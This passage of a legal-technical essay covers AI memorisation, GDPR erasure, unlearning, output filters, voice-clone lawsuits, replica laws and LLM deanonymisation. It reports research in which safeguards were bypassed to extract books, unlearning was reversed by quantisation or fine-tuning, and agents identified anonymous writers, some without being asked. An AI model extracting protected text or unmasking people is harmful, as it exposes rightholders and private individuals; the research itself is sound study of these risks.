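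The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different facts. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that both sides in London agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images. Another claimant might dispute this. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of its most duplicated training pictures, and found about a hundred near-copies. An English court shown such evidence for a particular photograph might well reach the Munich result for it.

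None of these rulings is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the appeal as pending in August 2026. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Personal data in the weights

A model can contain personal data without containing a copy of anyone's work. If its output discloses the friend's illness in new words, the narrator's copyright is irrelevant, but the GDPR may apply.

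Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. In its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, it reasoned that training breaks a name into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so no token identifies anybody. On this view, people could demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, and training a model unlawfully would not make it unlawful to use.

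The point about tokens is weak because every text file stores names as numbers. The important question is whether someone can extract the name and the fact together. The authority's better argument was that extracting such data could take disproportionate effort, in which case EU law might not treat the person as identifiable.

The EDPB took up that question five months later in Opinion 28/2024, and rejected a general answer. A regulator has to examine each model, and may treat it as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant:

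1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
2. that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, the regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. Relevant evidence includes how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it trained the model in a way that limits memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. A voice generator tuned on one person's recordings to mimic her cannot be anonymous, so the narrator could treat a clone of her voice as personal data.

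In the Munich case, GEMA had to prove its claim by producing outputs that matched its lyrics. The EDPB's test instead requires the developer to document why it considers its model anonymous, and a regulator can find a breach of the GDPR if the documents are inadequate. This helps the friend, who may not know what question would make the model reveal her illness.

### How much models memorise

Researchers usually test memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues correctly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues improved on this by calculating the probability of the correct continuation. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the 50-token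 continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. To reach 50%, the model needs an average of about 98.6% per token, which is hard to explain unless it has stored the passage.

By that standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, after whom the case against Meta is named. The team found that even the largest models had not memorised most books.

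Repetition probably explains much of the difference, because popular books appear all over the web in quotations and pirated copies. A model can also hold only a limited amount. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models built like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for larger models than the ones they tested, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 32 gigabytes, while Llama 3.1's training text came to roughly 60,000 gigabytes.

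The narrator's novel is therefore likely to have left only a statistical trace, unless it became a bestseller. Her friend cannot rely on the same reasoning, because a short fact takes up very little room. In 2021, Carlini and another group of researchers extracted a person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2, although those details appeared in only one document in the training data.

Safeguards on commercial chatbots don't reliably stop them from reproducing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four companies' systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word without the researchers bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Companies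 have since replaced these models, but the results make Hamburg's argument about disproportionate effort harder to defend as a general rule.

Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy. This method adds random noise to the adjustments, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without any one passage. Formally, for datasets D and D′ that differ by one passage, and any set S of possible models,

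P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it had trained this way with ε = 2, and its tests detected no memorisation. But the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers a single passage, so it is weaker for a fact that several pages repeat.

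### Retraining and shards

Once a model has memorised something, the surest remedy is to delete the material from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. OpenAI told the Munich court that this would take six months. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as the default solution but an impractical one, because the computing for a large model can cost millions of dollars. A developer couldn't retrain a model for every removal request.

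Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They called it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", and it works as follows:

1. The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. It feeds in each shard one slice at a time and saves the model after every slice.
3. When a user asks a question, the separate models vote or the system averages their answers.
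4. When someone asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard with her data, goes back to the version saved before that slice, and retrains only from there.

With ten shards of equal size, one deletion affects one shard, so the developer repeats at most a tenth of the training. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A given shard escapes a random deletion with a probability of 9/10, and escapes 20 of them with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. On average, 20 deletions therefore affect

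10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8 shards.

If the developer handles all 20 requests together, it saves about 12% of a full retraining, ignoring slices. If it handles them one at a time, it repeats a tenth of a training run 20 times, which adds up to two full runs.

A developer could do better by putting the material most likely to attract removal requests, such as personal blogs, into one or two shards. But the narrator's post might also be on other sites, and the developer would have to find every copy. SISA also suits large language models badly because each separate model learns from only part of the data. Ten models each trained on a tenth of the web are unlikely to match one trained on all of it. Even in Bourtoule's tests on much smaller models, SISA made deletion only 1.36 times as fast for a demanding image-recognition task.

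### Editing the weights

Recently, researchers have mostly tried to avoid retraining by changing the existing weights. The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the "forget set", the material to be removed, by making the correct next token less likely instead of more likely. At the same time, it usually continues ordinary training on a "retain set" so that the model keeps its other abilities.

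To find out whether the removal has worked, researchers would ideally compare the edited model with one that was never trained on the material. They can rarely afford to train that second model, so they may instead ask the edited model questions about the removed text, measure how many words of it the model still produces, or test whether an attacker can tell that it was once in the training data. Kang and colleagues point out that a low word overlap can mislead, because the model may still paraphrase the same information. They found no widely accepted standard for verifying that material has been removed from a model.

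Tests published in 2025 had mostly discouraging results. In *MUSE*, Weijia Shi and colleagues tried eight methods of removing news articles and the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion weights. Most of the methods stopped the models from reciting the text, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data, and all of them damaged the models' other abilities. The simplest method left a model unable to answer questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. Performance also got worse as the researchers removed more text or handled several removal requests in a row, as a developer would have to in practice.

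Edited models can also recover material that seemed to have been removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied quantisation, a routine step that rounds a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They tested removal methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the edited models retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, but 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding erases many of these changes.

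Brief further training can also bring back removed information. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues reported that they could undo leading removal methods within 16 steps of extra training. They studied dangerous scientific knowledge, so the result may not carry over exactly to personal information such as a blogger's diagnosis, but it suggests that these methods often hide information instead of removing it.

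A more promising method is to edit a model and then train a new one to imitate its answers. The new model starts from partly random weights, so it learns what appears in those answers but not the suppressed information that remains in the edited model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues found that this came close to the robustness of full retraining with 60 to 80% of the computing. That reduction is still far too small to make individual requests practical.

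### Filters on what a model produces

A developer can use filters to block unwanted outputs without changing the model's weights. Filters are cheap, work immediately, and can settle a dispute. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question.

Filters that look for exact matches are easy to evade. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could pass such a filter by changing the text slightly, for example by writing it in capital letters. Filters that look for names, by contrast, block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also would not write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because it falsely described him as a convicted criminal. This kept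 other people called Brian Hood out of its answers too.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2025 that developers prefer general rules against revealing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. Such rules would suit the friend better than a name filter, because she would not need to know about the post. But a filter, like a consent check, does not bind anyone who runs downloaded weights.

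### Who can order deletion

The GDPR entitles a person to erasure if, for example, the developer used her data unlawfully or she has objected successfully. The right plainly covers the dataset, but it covers the weights only if they still contain her personal data. A developer that persuades the regulator its model is anonymous therefore need not erase anything from it. The law lists several exceptions, such as freedom of expression, but cost is not among them, so a strict reading could require a developer to retrain a model for one person.

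Regulators have been more flexible. The CNIL accepts that a developer may rely on filters where retraining would be disproportionate, and suggests that the developer handle requests together when it next retrains the model. Pistilli and Trevelin think developers are very likely not respecting people's rights to withdraw consent and have their data deleted. A complaint noyb filed in April 2024 supports their view. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct or erase a false date of birth, and according to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not do so without blocking everything else ChatGPT said about him.

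Copyright owners can ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. US law extends this to articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced, which might include a model that recites a novel, even if the court did not consider its weights a copy. *The New York Times* asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed on this basis in 2023. German law also provides for destruction, unless it would be disproportionate. The Munich judges ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics, not to destroy its models, but the effect may be similar. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers could comply by using filters, obtaining licences and retraining later versions. Filters would help with the part of the order about answers, but they probably would not satisfy the part about the weights, because the judges thought a copy could exist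 even if it was hard to retrieve.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than either. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. The following year the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

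In these cases the FTC only had to show that the companies had built their models with data they should not have used, not that the models contained anyone's photograph or body weight. This approach avoids the dispute about memorisation and gives a company no reason to argue that its model is anonymous. But only the FTC can start such a case, and the models it ordered companies to delete were specialised and far cheaper to replace than a general assistant.

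| Remedy | Who can seek it | Dataset | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR erasure | The person the data are about | Yes | Only if the model still contains her personal data |
| Copyright order to stop or destroy | The rightholder | Yes, for unlawful copies | In Munich, if the model has memorised the work; in London, not on the facts in *Getty* |
| FTC order | The FTC alone | Yes | Yes, if the company built the model with data it obtained or kept wrongly |

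None of these remedies works well once a developer has published the weights. The GDPR requires a company that erases a person's data to notify everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a model has been downloaded millions of times, its developer would probably rely on that exception.

### Whether removal makes up for unlawful training

Suppose a developer could remove the narrator's novel perfectly. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it would still be liable for having trained on the book. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the edited model answers every prompt exactly as a model that never saw the novel would. Their case has three main parts:

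1. Copyright infringement is complete at the moment of copying. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft.
2. Copying may also break a contract, such as a website's terms of use, or the rules on unfair competition. A copyright exception does not necessarily excuse that.
3. The developer may keep value it gained from the novel, so a court might have to take away its profits or even the model.

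They conclude that developers should be able to prove where their data came from before training begins.

The first part of the argument is correct. In *Bartz*, Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated books that it said had not gone into any commercial model, so keeping the books out of a model is no defence to unlawful downloading. But the argument also assumes that training without permission infringes copyright. Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria found such training to be fair use in the cases before them, and if a court agrees with them, there may be no infringement from training to cure.

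The claim that the model remains tainted is harder to accept. Utsunomiya and colleagues say that the edited weights are still a copy because an expert could recover the text from them. The rounding experiments show that this describes most of today's methods well, but it fits poorly with their assumption of perfect removal. If nobody could recover the novel, the weights would not be a copy even under the Munich test, and the case for destroying the model would have to rest on the third part. Courts could then take the profits attributable to the novel without destroying the model, though for most books that sum would be tiny.

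### Proportionate remedies

The main argument for a proportionate remedy is that a model contains very little of any one person's material. Destroying the model over one blog post would hurt its users and waste the training done lawfully on other material. The threat of destruction would also give each claimant enormous bargaining power. An author whose novel added a few dollars to a model's value could demand millions to let the developer keep running it.

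OpenAI made a version of this argument in Munich. It said that its technology mattered to education, research and the economy, and asked for six months to comply. The judges refused, reasoning that other companies offered similar models, that OpenAI could buy a licence, and that it had known about GEMA's complaint for a year, twice as long as it said it needed to train a new model. They did not decide whether proportionality could ever limit such an order in a copyright case, because OpenAI had not shown any special hardship.

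A delay in removing the material may matter less than it seems, because developers replace their models often. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot more than six months before the judgment. A court or regulator could therefore order a developer to filter the material now and exclude it from the next model. It could reserve destruction for companies that acted in bad faith or models that exist mainly to exploit the data. A voice generator tuned on the narrator's recordings would be an easy case for deletion, since it would have little value without them.

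Such an order would serve copyright owners better than the friend. GEMA may never need OpenAI to remove a lyric, because it can use the court order to negotiate a licence. The friend needs the information gone. Until the next model replaces this one, she would depend on a filter, and the model might infer her illness again from other data.

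## Imitated voices and faces

Copyright in a recording largely does not cover imitations of the voice, so a personality right seems better suited to protecting a narrator from an AI clone. Courts in New York and Beijing have considered both kinds of right in disputes over cloned voices.

### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who took work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In 2019 an anonymous customer paid Sage $400 to read what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, and told her the recordings would only be used internally. The next year another customer paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that he promised to use only for academic research. Both customers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sells computer-generated voice-overs. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They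 then found that Lovo had been offering clones of both their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

They sued the following year. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) decided which of their claims could go ahead. He had to assume their account was true, so he did not find that Lovo had broken the law.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording | Continues | Lovo allegedly used a clip in a pitch to investors and on YouTube |
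| Copyright: training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | They never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | The law allows new recordings that imitate old ones |
| Trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a brand, and Lovo openly sold them as clones |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Continues | Lovo allegedly used their voices in trade without written consent |
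| New York consumer law | Continues | Lovo told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights |
| Contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages could count as a written agreement |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It largely repeated the contract claim |
| Conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law takes their place |

Oetken treated an AI clone like a human impersonator for copyright purposes, however good the imitation was. He left open what would happen if a clone reproduced an entire recording, with the same words and sounds.

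The actors rewrote their training claim. Lovo called the new version "conclusory, speculative" in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) and asked Oetken to dismiss it too. The case was still before him on 31 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list of AI lawsuits, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). If the training claim goes ahead, Lovo can still argue fair use.

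The trademark claim failed because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and Lehrman and Sage's clients were buying the voice itself. The same reasoning would apply to most narrators. Oetken accepted that a voice can identify a source, for example when an advertiser imitates a celebrity to suggest an endorsement. But he compared Lehrman and Sage's claim to a case about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters lost because the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. Oetken also feared that a trademark in a voice would let an established actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar.

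New York's Civil Rights Law gave the actors a much better claim. It forbids anyone to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital replicas of living people, because legislators had added a section on replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a portrait. He saw no reason to treat voices differently, since an earlier ruling had described the law as protecting "a person's identity, not merely a property interest". Selling the clones under invented names did not defeat the claim.

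The actors had only a year to sue under this law, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had published the voices well over a year before they sued. Oetken thought the year might restart as the software kept producing new clips. This would help people who discover a clone late, as many will.

If the actors' account is right, a right based on identity covers the clones, while copyright clearly covers only a short clip of Sage. The questions the actors had asked on Fiverr also mattered, because Fiverr's standard terms let a customer use a voice-over forever for almost any purpose except commercials, and the permitted uses might have included training. Oetken thought the promises customers made in reply could override those terms. An actor who had not asked might have no copyright claim over training.

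### A licensed recording in Beijing

Lovo had allegedly broken its promises about the recordings. In the Beijing case, the company that owned the recordings had agreed to their use.

A voice actor named Yin made recordings for a media company, which held the copyright. The media company gave them to a software company, with permission to copy and modify them for commercial products. The software company used one of the recordings to build a text-to-speech voice, and an app got access to that voice through other firms. Yin came across her voice in other people's work, traced it to the app and sued all five companies.

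The Beijing Internet Court, which handles online disputes, ruled for her in April 2024. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. China's Civil Code protects a voice if people can recognise whose it is.
2. This protection extends to an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with the speaker by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. They could in Yin's case.
3. Copyright in a recording does not include the power to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. That needed Yin's permission, and nobody had asked her.

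The judges ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000. They considered the market value of similar products and how widely the voice had been played. The other three companies did not have to pay damages because they were not at fault. The judges also ordered an apology.

Under copyright alone, the media company's permission would probably have settled the case. The ruling means that a developer may need two permissions for one recording, which makes licensed data more expensive to use. The burden is reasonable when a company is cloning one person, because it knows whom to ask. Getting permission from thousands of speakers would be much harder, but the Beijing test would require this only if people could recognise the individual speakers in the model's output.

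### When a voice only sounds similar

Companies often reply that the voice is not the claimant's. In Japan, an anonymous TikTok account posted more than 180 videos narrated in a deep voice like that of the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda, who asked for them to be deleted. The defence argued that the AI voice sounded like Tsuda's but was not his. On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised a right in one's voice for the first time in Japan (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). The presiding judge called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait".

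Tsuda still lost, because the account had already closed and there was nothing left to delete. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the judges did not decide whether the account had infringed his own rights. The ruling should therefore be more useful to future voice actors than it was to him.

David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, has sued Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Google has said the voice comes from an actor it hired. In October 2026, a California judge let the case go ahead (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

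If Google is right, the hired actor and Greene have similar voices, and the actor has as good a claim as Greene to earn a living from his natural voice. A right to exclude everyone who sounds similar would favour whichever of them became famous first.

US courts have partly avoided this problem by looking for deliberate imitation. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a television commercial. She had refused to sing in it, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The court limited its ruling to widely known singers with distinctive voices, which would leave out most audiobook narrators. With AI, evidence of deliberate imitation might be in the training data or the instructions to engineers, which a claimant cannot see before a lawsuit.

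### Three laws on digital replicas

Tennessee, the US Congress and Denmark have each tried to regulate AI imitations. The figures for licences and protection after death under the NO FAKES bill come from the version senators introduced in 2025.

| | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill | Danish bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, with a separate right for performers |
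| Licence or sale | Both | Licences of up to ten years; no sale during life | Consent to an imitation; no express right to sell |
| After death | Ten years, then until two years pass without commercial use | Ten years, renewable while the heirs use the right, up to 70 years | 50 years |
| Training | Not covered in itself | Not covered in itself | Not covered |
| Status | In force since July 2024 | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Still a proposal in April 2026 |

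The two American texts also apply to companies that offer imitation tools. In Tennessee, a company can be liable if the main purpose or function of its software is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. This rule would probably cover a website that sells cloned voices of country singers. It fits a general audio model less well, because such a model has many other uses, even though it may be able to imitate thousands of people.

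The Danish bill would ban sharing realistic imitations of a person's characteristics without her consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The ban would not be limited to commercial imitations, so it could protect a teenager whose classmates post a fake video of her. The New York law that helped Lehrman and Sage would protect her only if someone had used the video for advertising or trade.

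Denmark would put these rules in its Copyright Act, although a face is not a work with an author. Jensen notes the objection that privacy and personality law would suit the rules better, since most people are mainly concerned about their privacy and reputation. Italy chose criminal law instead. Since October 2025, anyone there who causes unjust harm by sharing a misleading AI imitation without consent can go to prison for one to five years.

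Putting the right in a copyright statute has some practical appeal, because online platforms already have procedures for removing infringing material. It would do little harm if the right stayed with the person. But lawmakers or courts might later treat a face like the other things the Copyright Act covers, which owners can usually sell.

Under both American texts, a dead person's heirs can eventually lose the right if they do not use it. A family that wants to keep a dead singer's voice out of advertisements might therefore have to license it for some use, or lose the power to stop strangers from cloning it. Denmark's fixed term would let the family refuse every offer for 50 years. If the purpose is to respect the dead person, Denmark's rule makes more sense than one that rewards heirs who sell.

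Even heirs who agree to a replica may find it hard to control. Before he died in 2024, the actor James Earl Jones, who voiced Darth Vader, let Lucasfilm recreate his voice from old recordings. The next year, with his family's approval, the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Vader character that could talk to players. Players soon got the character to swear, and the game's maker had to correct this.

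### Selling control of oneself

Jennifer Rothman, the law professor who criticised the NO FAKES bill's long licences, described the wider problem in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012). If a person can transfer the right to her likeness, someone else may end up owning it. The new owner could put her face on products she dislikes, or stop her from using it herself. She might also lose the right without choosing to sell it, since creditors could try to seize it. Ron Goldman's family once asked a court for O.J. Simpson's publicity rights to help pay the damages Simpson owed for Goldman's death, but the judge refused.

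In the Lovo case, Oetken cites Rothman's later work and gives two examples from trademark law. The explorer Jacques Cousteau signed his intellectual property over to the Cousteau Society, which later used it against his granddaughter when she wanted to use his name and likeness in her business. In the second example, a judge ordered a social media influencer to give her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name. An appeals court later set aside part of the order.

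AI makes Rothman's warning more serious. A company that bought the rights in an actor's voice in 1990 still needed the actor to read the script, so he could refuse a line he found offensive. With a clone, the buyer no longer needs the actor's cooperation. One of Lovo's founders said that customers could make a cloned voice "say anything that you want".

Performers reply that they need something to license. Yamaguchi notes that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have both let the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs replicate their voices. *Haelan* suggests that exclusive licences can meet this need without permanent sales.

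An actor near the end of his life might get more money for his family by selling all the rights to his voice and likeness at once, which the NO FAKES bill would ban. But hardly anyone can predict what a voice clone will be able to do in twenty years, so a seller is likely to misjudge what he is giving up.

Licences need limits too, because a narrator who signs a new ten-year licence with every job could lose as much control as one who sells. The 2025 version of the bill requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A California law in force since 2025 makes a contract term unenforceable if it would let a replica replace work the performer could have done herself, does not describe the uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing her. These rules would help the narrator more than a ban on sales alone.

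### Imitating a style

A model can also imitate how someone writes, paints or sings without copying a particular work or impersonating them. Copyright does not protect a style, and personality rights usually require a recognisable name, face or voice.

The musician Jason Isbell and several others are testing this limit in Massachusetts. They accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting what makes them identifiable, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The Tokyo Ticker reports that they rely on the right of publicity, not copyright. They say a user can type in a musician's name and get a song that evokes that musician. Suno answers that users write the prompts, that its system replaces musicians' names with genre descriptions, and that nobody can own a style.

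On 24 November 2026 sixteen more acts joined the case, including The Chicks and the estates of two dead musicians. The next day the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case, but only because the musicians had replaced the complaint Suno wanted dismissed, so Suno can ask again. The claim now extends to a newer model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. If that model still imitates named musicians, a licence from a record company would raise the same question as the media company's permission in Beijing.

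A singer's voice is often hard to separate from their style. The Beijing judges counted pronunciation among the things that made Yin recognisable, and a singer's phrasing may be just as distinctive. Voice and style are easier to separate in writing, because a text has no literal voice, but readers may still mistake an imitation for the real thing. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, with his permission, and put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. Experts on his work then tried to pick out his answer to each question from a set of five, four of which came from the model. They were right about 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

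Imitations can copy opinions too. Jurcys and colleagues cite an experiment that built AI simulations of 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they answered the same questions again. The replica laws would generally not apply to such a simulation without a realistic voice or face, though in Europe the data behind it could still be personal data.

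A general right over style would go too far, because writers and musicians learn by imitating others, and the first person to use a style could exclude everyone who came later. A narrower rule could forbid companies to pass off an imitation as a person's own work, or to use her name to sell it. This is close to Kant's objection to a publisher who speaks in an author's name. The rule would not protect an author from cheap books in her style that don't mention her, the harm Judge Chhabria called market dilution.

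### The narrator's options

Suppose the producer of the narrator's audiobook owns the recordings and licenses them to a company that clones her voice. She could not rely on copyright, but she might win under New York's Civil Rights Law if she had never given written consent, and the Beijing ruling would support her in China. She would not need to be famous in either place, as long as people could recognise her. She should check whether her recording contract mentions replicas or AI before signing.

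If she had sold the rights to her voice under Tennessee's law, the buyer could decide what the clone says and might object if she licensed her voice to anyone else. The NO FAKES bill would prevent that sale. Her heirs could stop new clones under any of the three replica laws, but under the American ones they might have to continue selling her voice to keep the right.

None of these laws would help her much if a company blended her voice with thousands of others. The company could use her work to produce a voice that doesn't sound like her or anybody else. She would then need a right over the training itself. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI or other voice technology. In the summer of 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the claims, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice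 Actors' Suits* (2026).

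## What capable systems can learn about people who gave them nothing

Even if a developer left the narrator's novel, blog and recordings out of its training data, its model could still infer a lot about her from a few messages that someone else pasted in. Copyright, erasure rights and opt-outs mostly apply to particular copies of data. These protections weaken as models need less text about each person and can infer the rest from what they have learned about other people.

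### Traits inferred from ordinary remarks

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what language models could infer about strangers. In one example, a forum user complained about an intersection where he always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that he lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles with what they could tell about each user's age, sex, income, location and four other attributes. They could use search engines and see which forums people had posted in, while GPT-4 saw only the comments. Its first guess still matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were fairly sure of, with the best results on sex (97.8%) and the worst on income (62.5%). These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, some of which may be wrong. Using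 GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to blank out names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because local slang and other context remained. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported that GPT-4 extracted an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user.

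A model can memorise only what was in its training data, but it can draw inferences from any text a user gives it. Unlearning methods therefore do little to prevent these inferences. Even a model that had never seen the narrator's blog could read a new post and guess her age.

### Naming anonymous writers

Many people write candidly online because they don't use their real names. Identifying them used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, a model that can search the web and carry out several steps on its own. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They then summarised the users' posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess the rest. Each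 search cost between $1 and $4.

These users had not been hiding, so someone more careful would be harder to find. People also become easier to identify as they post more. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users across forums by the films they discussed. They succeeded for 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

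A real attacker may not know whether the person is in the database at all, which makes mistakes more likely. Let π be the share of people searched for who are in it. Let T be the share of those people whom the attack names correctly, and W the share for whom it names someone else. Let F be the share of the people missing from the database for whom it names somebody anyway. The share of its answers that are right is then

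πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50%, and W and F are both 1%. If everyone is in the database, 98% of the answers are right. If only one person in a hundred is in it, a third are right. An attacker can reduce errors by accepting only the most confident answers. When only one person in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues could still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of answers right.

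Removing names from a text before publishing it no longer gives much protection. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals after redacting identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later searched the whole collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

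Nobody outside Anthropic could be certain of those matches, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicised themselves on Reddit. The best systems named the right person in about 48% of them. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so in 15 to 28% without searching the web. The researchers then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one system had solved. When they masked names and places, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Telling the models to respect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across it.

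An agent may also identify people without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening during ordinary analytical tasks.

The newest models can sometimes recognise an author from a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine learning conference and never made public. The model named the right author for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the past year.

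How accurately the model identified a writer depended on how much of that person's writing it had seen in training. The journalist Kelsey Piper found in April that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished passages of 150 words. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she writes that it even recognised work she wrote in high school. But according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), it could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

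A right to keep one's writing out of training still gives some protection against being identified. If developers had left out the narrator's novel and blog, a model would be less likely to recognise her in an anonymous post about her employer. Her friend has published nothing, so the friend's style is less likely to identify her, but the details of her life still could.

### Simulating a person

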